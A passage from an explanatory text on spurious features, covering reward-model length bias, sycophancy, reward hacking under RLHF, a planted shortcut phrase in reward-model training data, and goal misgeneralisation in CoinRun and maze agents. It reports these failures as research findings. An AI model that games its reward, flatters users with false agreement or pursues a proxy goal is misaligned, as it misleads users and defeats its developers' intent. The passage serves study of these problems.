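Without domain labels, a method needs other information or an assumption to separate spurious features, such as colour, from stable ones, such as shape, because the pooled data alone can't show which are spurious. ZIN relies on the choice of auxiliary information, FEED and XRM on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn, and group DRO on an annotator's list of suspect attributes. Someone who disagrees with the result should question that information or assumption, just as they could question whether labelled domains represent the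 places where the model will be used.

A method without group labels may also depend on human judgement in a less direct way. The people who built Waterbirds decided that the bird matters and the background doesn't, and they scored models accordingly. If researchers keep the methods that do well on such datasets, they will select methods whose assumptions match that decision.

Inferred domains can still help someone decide which features a model should ignore. Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no domain labels. Among the images that the networks classified correctly without having trained on them, the planes were mostly against blue skies and the deer were in green landscapes. The misclassified planes and deer were less typical. XRM had found a possible shortcut that nobody had annotated, but whether a model should ignore the sky depends on where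 people will use the model.

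## What is spurious for a language model, a reward model or an agent?

A general-purpose language model answers questions from millions of people about almost anything, so its developers have no natural list of domains. They still have to choose a list, because whether a feature is spurious or a real part of quality can depend on the set of prompts.

### Length and agreement with the user

A *reward model* gives a reply a numerical score r. Developers train it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, after a human rater has marked the better reply in each pair. They usually assume that

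P(the rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

so the rater has a 73% chance of preferring a reply that scores one point higher. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The input X is a prompt with two replies, the label Y is the rater's choice, and a domain might be the prompts from one website or the judgements of one group of raters.

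Suppose that raters prefer the longer reply 90% of the time when the prompt asks for an explanation, but 10% of the time when it asks for a command to paste into a terminal. The longer reply then wins 82% of comparisons on a website where 10% of prompts ask for commands, and 42% on a website where 60% do. Length alone is therefore an unstable predictor, but length together with the kind of request predicts the choice equally well on both sites, as smoking did together with asbestos exposure. So length is not spurious relative to these websites, and a reward model that ignored it would lose useful information.

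Suppose a second group of raters skims the replies and picks the longer one 90% of the time, whatever the request. The two groups then usually give opposite verdicts on the same pair of commands, and knowing the request doesn't explain the disagreement. Length is spurious relative to a set of domains that includes both groups.

Whether it is right to agree with the user also depends on the prompts. Agreeing is usually right on prompts where 90% of users' claims are true, and usually wrong on a collection of common misconceptions. *Sycophancy* is excessive agreement, such as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise reject. Comparing groups of raters may not expose it, because every group may like agreement, even with false claims. In that case the fault is in the label, which records what pleased the rater instead of what was true.

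### Training a reward model to ignore them

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a standard reward model's scores and reply length, although the training data contained no explicit preference for longer replies.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method intended to separate such features from the rest. It splits the network's internal representation of a prompt and reply into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. A penalty limits how much information the causal part holds. A second network is trained to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal part, while the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. A third is trained to reconstruct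 the original representation from both parts, which discourages the main network from discarding information.

The table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model and two earlier methods, InfoRM and GoalRM, on mathematics. InfoRM limits the information in a single representation, and GoalRM learns by contrasting preferred and rejected replies. The first two rows give the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the right reply higher. The last two give the share of problems that a language model solves after training with that reward model. Before this training, it solved 66.9% of the familiar kinds of problem and 80.0% of the new ones.

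| | Standard | InfoRM | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, familiar benchmarks | 67.9% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Reward model, new benchmarks | 83.0% | 82.5% | 82.2% | 85.6% |
| Language model, familiar benchmarks | 67.8% | 48.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Language model, new benchmarks | 83.1% | 49.9% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

InfoRM was almost as accurate as the standard reward model on held-out pairs, but the language model trained with it became much worse at solving problems. RLHF creates a new domain because the language model keeps moving towards replies that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and accuracy on existing pairs can fail to predict it. CausalRM did best in all four rows, though its final lead over GoalRM was only 1.5 and 1.1 points. On MATH, a familiar benchmark, it was a less accurate reward model than the standard one (58.4%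 against 60.2%), but the language model trained with it solved 56.1% of the problems, compared with 50.1% for the one trained with the standard reward model.

Yang and colleagues also planted a shortcut in a set of dialogues by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones in training, and to 30% of each in testing. The standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%. If the researchers added the phrase to each reply independently, 42% of the test pairs had it in exactly one reply. A model that always preferred the reply with the phrase in those pairs, and kept its old accuracy on the rest, would score 62%, so the standard model must have relied heavily on the phrase. Yang and colleagues describe this as a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't express agreement with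 anything the user has claimed.

It isn't clear why CausalRM resisted the phrase. In training pairs where only one reply contained the phrase, that reply was preferred 94% of the time. The second network removes anything that predicts preferences from the part the score ignores, so it should, if anything, push the phrase into the part the score uses. The limit on information may counteract this, but InfoRM has one too and lost 4.0 points. CausalRM receives no domain labels, and Lin and colleagues proved that it's impossible to identify which features are spurious from a single pool of data. Its success with this phrase is therefore weak evidence about other features.

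Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, are more explicit about the domains. They assume that the relation between a reply's real qualities and its true reward would stay the same if someone else labelled the replies or another system wrote them, while correlations with length or formatting might change. They don't test this by comparing labellers. In their method, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites replies to make them better or worse in one respect. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It is also trained on pairs of replies placed under an unrelated question, which it has to score equally because neither is relevant. Since only the question changes, nobody needs to list or edit the spurious features. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward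 models, rose by up to 5.4%. If the language model lists the wrong qualities, the reward model will learn to reward them.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that researchers often avoid editing length directly because it is very hard to cut a 100-word reply to 50 words without changing anything else about it. The paper instead penalises statistical dependence between length and the learned representation. It acknowledges that independence between the two is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance.

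### Stress tests

A *stress test* changes one aspect of an input, holds the rest fixed and measures how much the output changes. It compares two outputs for the same case, so it can reveal opposite effects that cancel out in an average. Fawkes and Evans showed that independence tests can miss such effects.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average) and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. An older model ranked the correct answer higher much more often when it was long. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes ranked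 a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Some edits should change an answer's score. Fein and colleagues also added an expression of doubt ("I'm not entirely sure") to some answers. They accept that a confident correct answer should score higher than a hesitant correct one, but both should score higher than a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt.

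A pass shows only that the reward model's scores barely changed under this edit on these inputs. The scores may still change under a different edit, or under the same edit in a conversation about medicine. Edits can also change more than the tester intended. A longer version of a proof may be harder to follow, so a model that adds half a point for length and subtracts half a point for lost clarity would pass while depending on both. A failure can be just as ambiguous, since a rewrite may alter style as well as length, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models are sensitive to how closely a text resembles the style of particular language models.

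Comparing existing replies of different lengths is less informative than changing the length of one. Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematics solutions by length and found that CausalRM's average score hardly varied between groups, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. But solutions of different lengths mostly belong to different problems. The usual training loss compares only the scores of replies to the same prompt, so adding five points to the score of every reply to one problem would leave the loss unchanged. We therefore can't tell from a flat average whether lengthening a particular solution would change its score.

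### What removal can cost

The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested were trained on data that their developers had curated to remove the preference for long replies. The models' preference for short wrong answers over long correct ones suggests that this curation went too far, because a reward model needs to reward correctness.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports a related trade-off. Two earlier corrections for length often improved accuracy when the better reply was shorter and reduced it when the better reply was longer. The reduction is weaker evidence that the corrections removed useful signal, since a model biased towards long replies gets those pairs right for the wrong reason. The paper's own method, which adjusts individual neurons, improved accuracy when the shorter reply was better, without reducing overall accuracy.

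Removing a reward model's preference for length doesn't have to harm performance. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports that its correction did not harm the reasoning or knowledge of the language models trained afterwards. Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between a reward model's representations of long and short correct answers, and removed the direction of that difference from every representation, much as ISR-Mean removes spurious directions. This reduced the effect of length without making the reward models less accurate on short answers. The same technique did not work well for sycophancy.

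Agreement with the user is harder to remove because a user's claim is often evidence about the right answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested language models on 1,000 questions that they had first answered wrongly. A simulated user then suggested the correct answer but said it was unsure. Models that were further trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards reasoning about the claim, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

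*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) suggests that models treat the user's claim much as they treat other information in the prompt. In its tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5's lower rate also meant missing useful corrections. Instructing a model to be less sycophantic reduced both kinds of change together, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. Telling models that only an independent grader would see their answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if they agree only to please the user.

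*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that suppressing sycophancy inside a model can also make it less likely to correct its own mistakes, and that the strength of this side effect depends on how much the model may write before answering.

### When two features always coincide

In all these examples, at least some data separate the spurious feature from the intended one. If two features coincide in every training example, the data don't distinguish them, and what the model learns depends on which one the training method favours.

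Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, measured this tendency. The researchers chose 37 features of text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and sycophantic or honest. For each pair of features, they made the values coincide in training. For example, they trained the model to tell Spanish code from English prose, using only those two kinds of passage. When they then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language.

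They assigned each feature a single number, its *feature strength*, chosen so that the difference between two strengths approximates how firmly the classifier follows one feature over the other:

average log-odds in favour of feature A ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the classifier would favour language by odds of about e⁵, or 148 to 1. To check the predictions, the researchers left out one pair at a time and calculated the strengths from the others. The strengths explained 74% of the variation in the results for fine-tuned models, in which all the weights are trained further, and 85% for *probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They correctly predicted which feature the classifier would favour in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

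Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on examples in which every lie is emotional would therefore probably learn to detect emotion. XRM and FEED assume that the easily learned feature is the shortcut, which would be correct in this case. Examples that break the coincidence help, and their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the training set. Adding a third combination of the two features, such as English code, was enough to get the fourth right in 69% of pairs, but it usually failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger.

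A feature's strength depends on the method, since the values for fine-tuning and for probes are only weakly related. With six coinciding features instead of two, the pattern only partly held. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label. For some pairs, reversing which values went together changed which feature won, and the researchers could not explain why. AI systems wrote and labelled the passages and carried out most of the experiments. The researchers think it is more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but they are about 80% confident in the overall picture.

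### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known example of two goals that coincide in training. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new domain but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

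Counting coins alone can hide the failure, because the coin is often in the agent's path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, while a baseline that chose at random between running right and jumping right collected it in 55.5%.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines two goals as indistinguishable in training if exactly the same behaviour is best for both in every training domain. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" roughly meet this condition in the original levels, so relative to those levels both goals are invariant and neither is spurious. Generating a different layout for every level doesn't help, because the relation between the coin and the end of the level never changes.

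The agent became much more likely to pursue the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region in one corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

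Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each level, and pursuing the wrong goal lowers its score in only a share α of them. Its average loss is then at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

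In their maze with cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be informative. In another maze, where a dish usually marked the cheese, 1% was enough. Training for much longer in that second maze helped only slightly, although the agent would have met many more informative levels. The share of informative levels therefore seems to have mattered more for this agent than their number, unlike in the text experiments.

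They propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, a gap called *regret*. Like group DRO, this gives more weight to the cases the model handles worst, but it doesn't need anyone to label them. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all their versions of this method succeeded when 1% of levels were informative. The method can fail if it estimates regret badly, and one version did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. If no informative levels appear, the method has none to select unless it can create them by editing other levels. It also needs the reward to be correct in those levels, which may be hard to guarantee in situations the designers didn't foresee.

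When the training levels fit more than one goal, the agent's preference can differ from one set-up to another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object one score per agent, much like a feature strength, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of pairs. Agents that learned one goal and then another still valued features of the first. Developers also train language models in stages, so this could matter for them too, but the agents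 in this study were small networks in simple mazes.

### Does broad training data supply the missing diversity?

Large language models learn from text by millions of writers, so we might expect most spurious correlations to fail somewhere in their training data. The two-feature example shows how this could help even without domain labels. In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. If we add cases from the reversed domain until they make up more than about 13% of the pool, colour becomes less reliable than shape, and ERM's predicted labels follow shape. Colour still affects ERM's confidence until these cases make up about 47%. Broad training data therefore helps if the exceptions are common enough, but a few exceptions in a very large dataset may change little.

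*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) offers some evidence that training on varied spurious correlations helps models avoid new ones. It took models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them on examples of many kinds of spurious correlation. The more kinds the training set contained, the better the models did on kinds they had not seen. They also did worse on ordinary images, perhaps because they had stopped using shortcuts that usually work. The researchers chose the examples for their spurious correlations, so the result doesn't show that training on a broad collection of text or images has the same effect.

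Other results show that narrow training can still teach a shortcut to a model with a broad background. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three common ways of training a language model further, using data with planted correlations. Methods that learn from preferences held up relatively well in mathematics, and imitating example answers worked better on tasks with long and complex contexts, but no method was best throughout. In the feature-strength experiments, Qwen3-1.7B's pretraining data almost certainly included both English code and Spanish prose, yet the fine-tuned model classified passages by language. Pretraining may have taught it to distinguish language from code, but could not have taught it which of the two the new labels were about.

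A written instruction can supply that information. When the researchers named the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning, the classifier relied more on that feature in the large majority of cases. With a larger model, this worked even when the intended feature was lying. The model has to understand the instruction for this to work, and broad training makes that possible.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in a simple grid world and told it what to reach. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the key had no use, its presence still influenced the agent's behaviour. The researchers suspect that the model had learned a shortcut by associating keys with progress in games, which holds in most games but not in this one.
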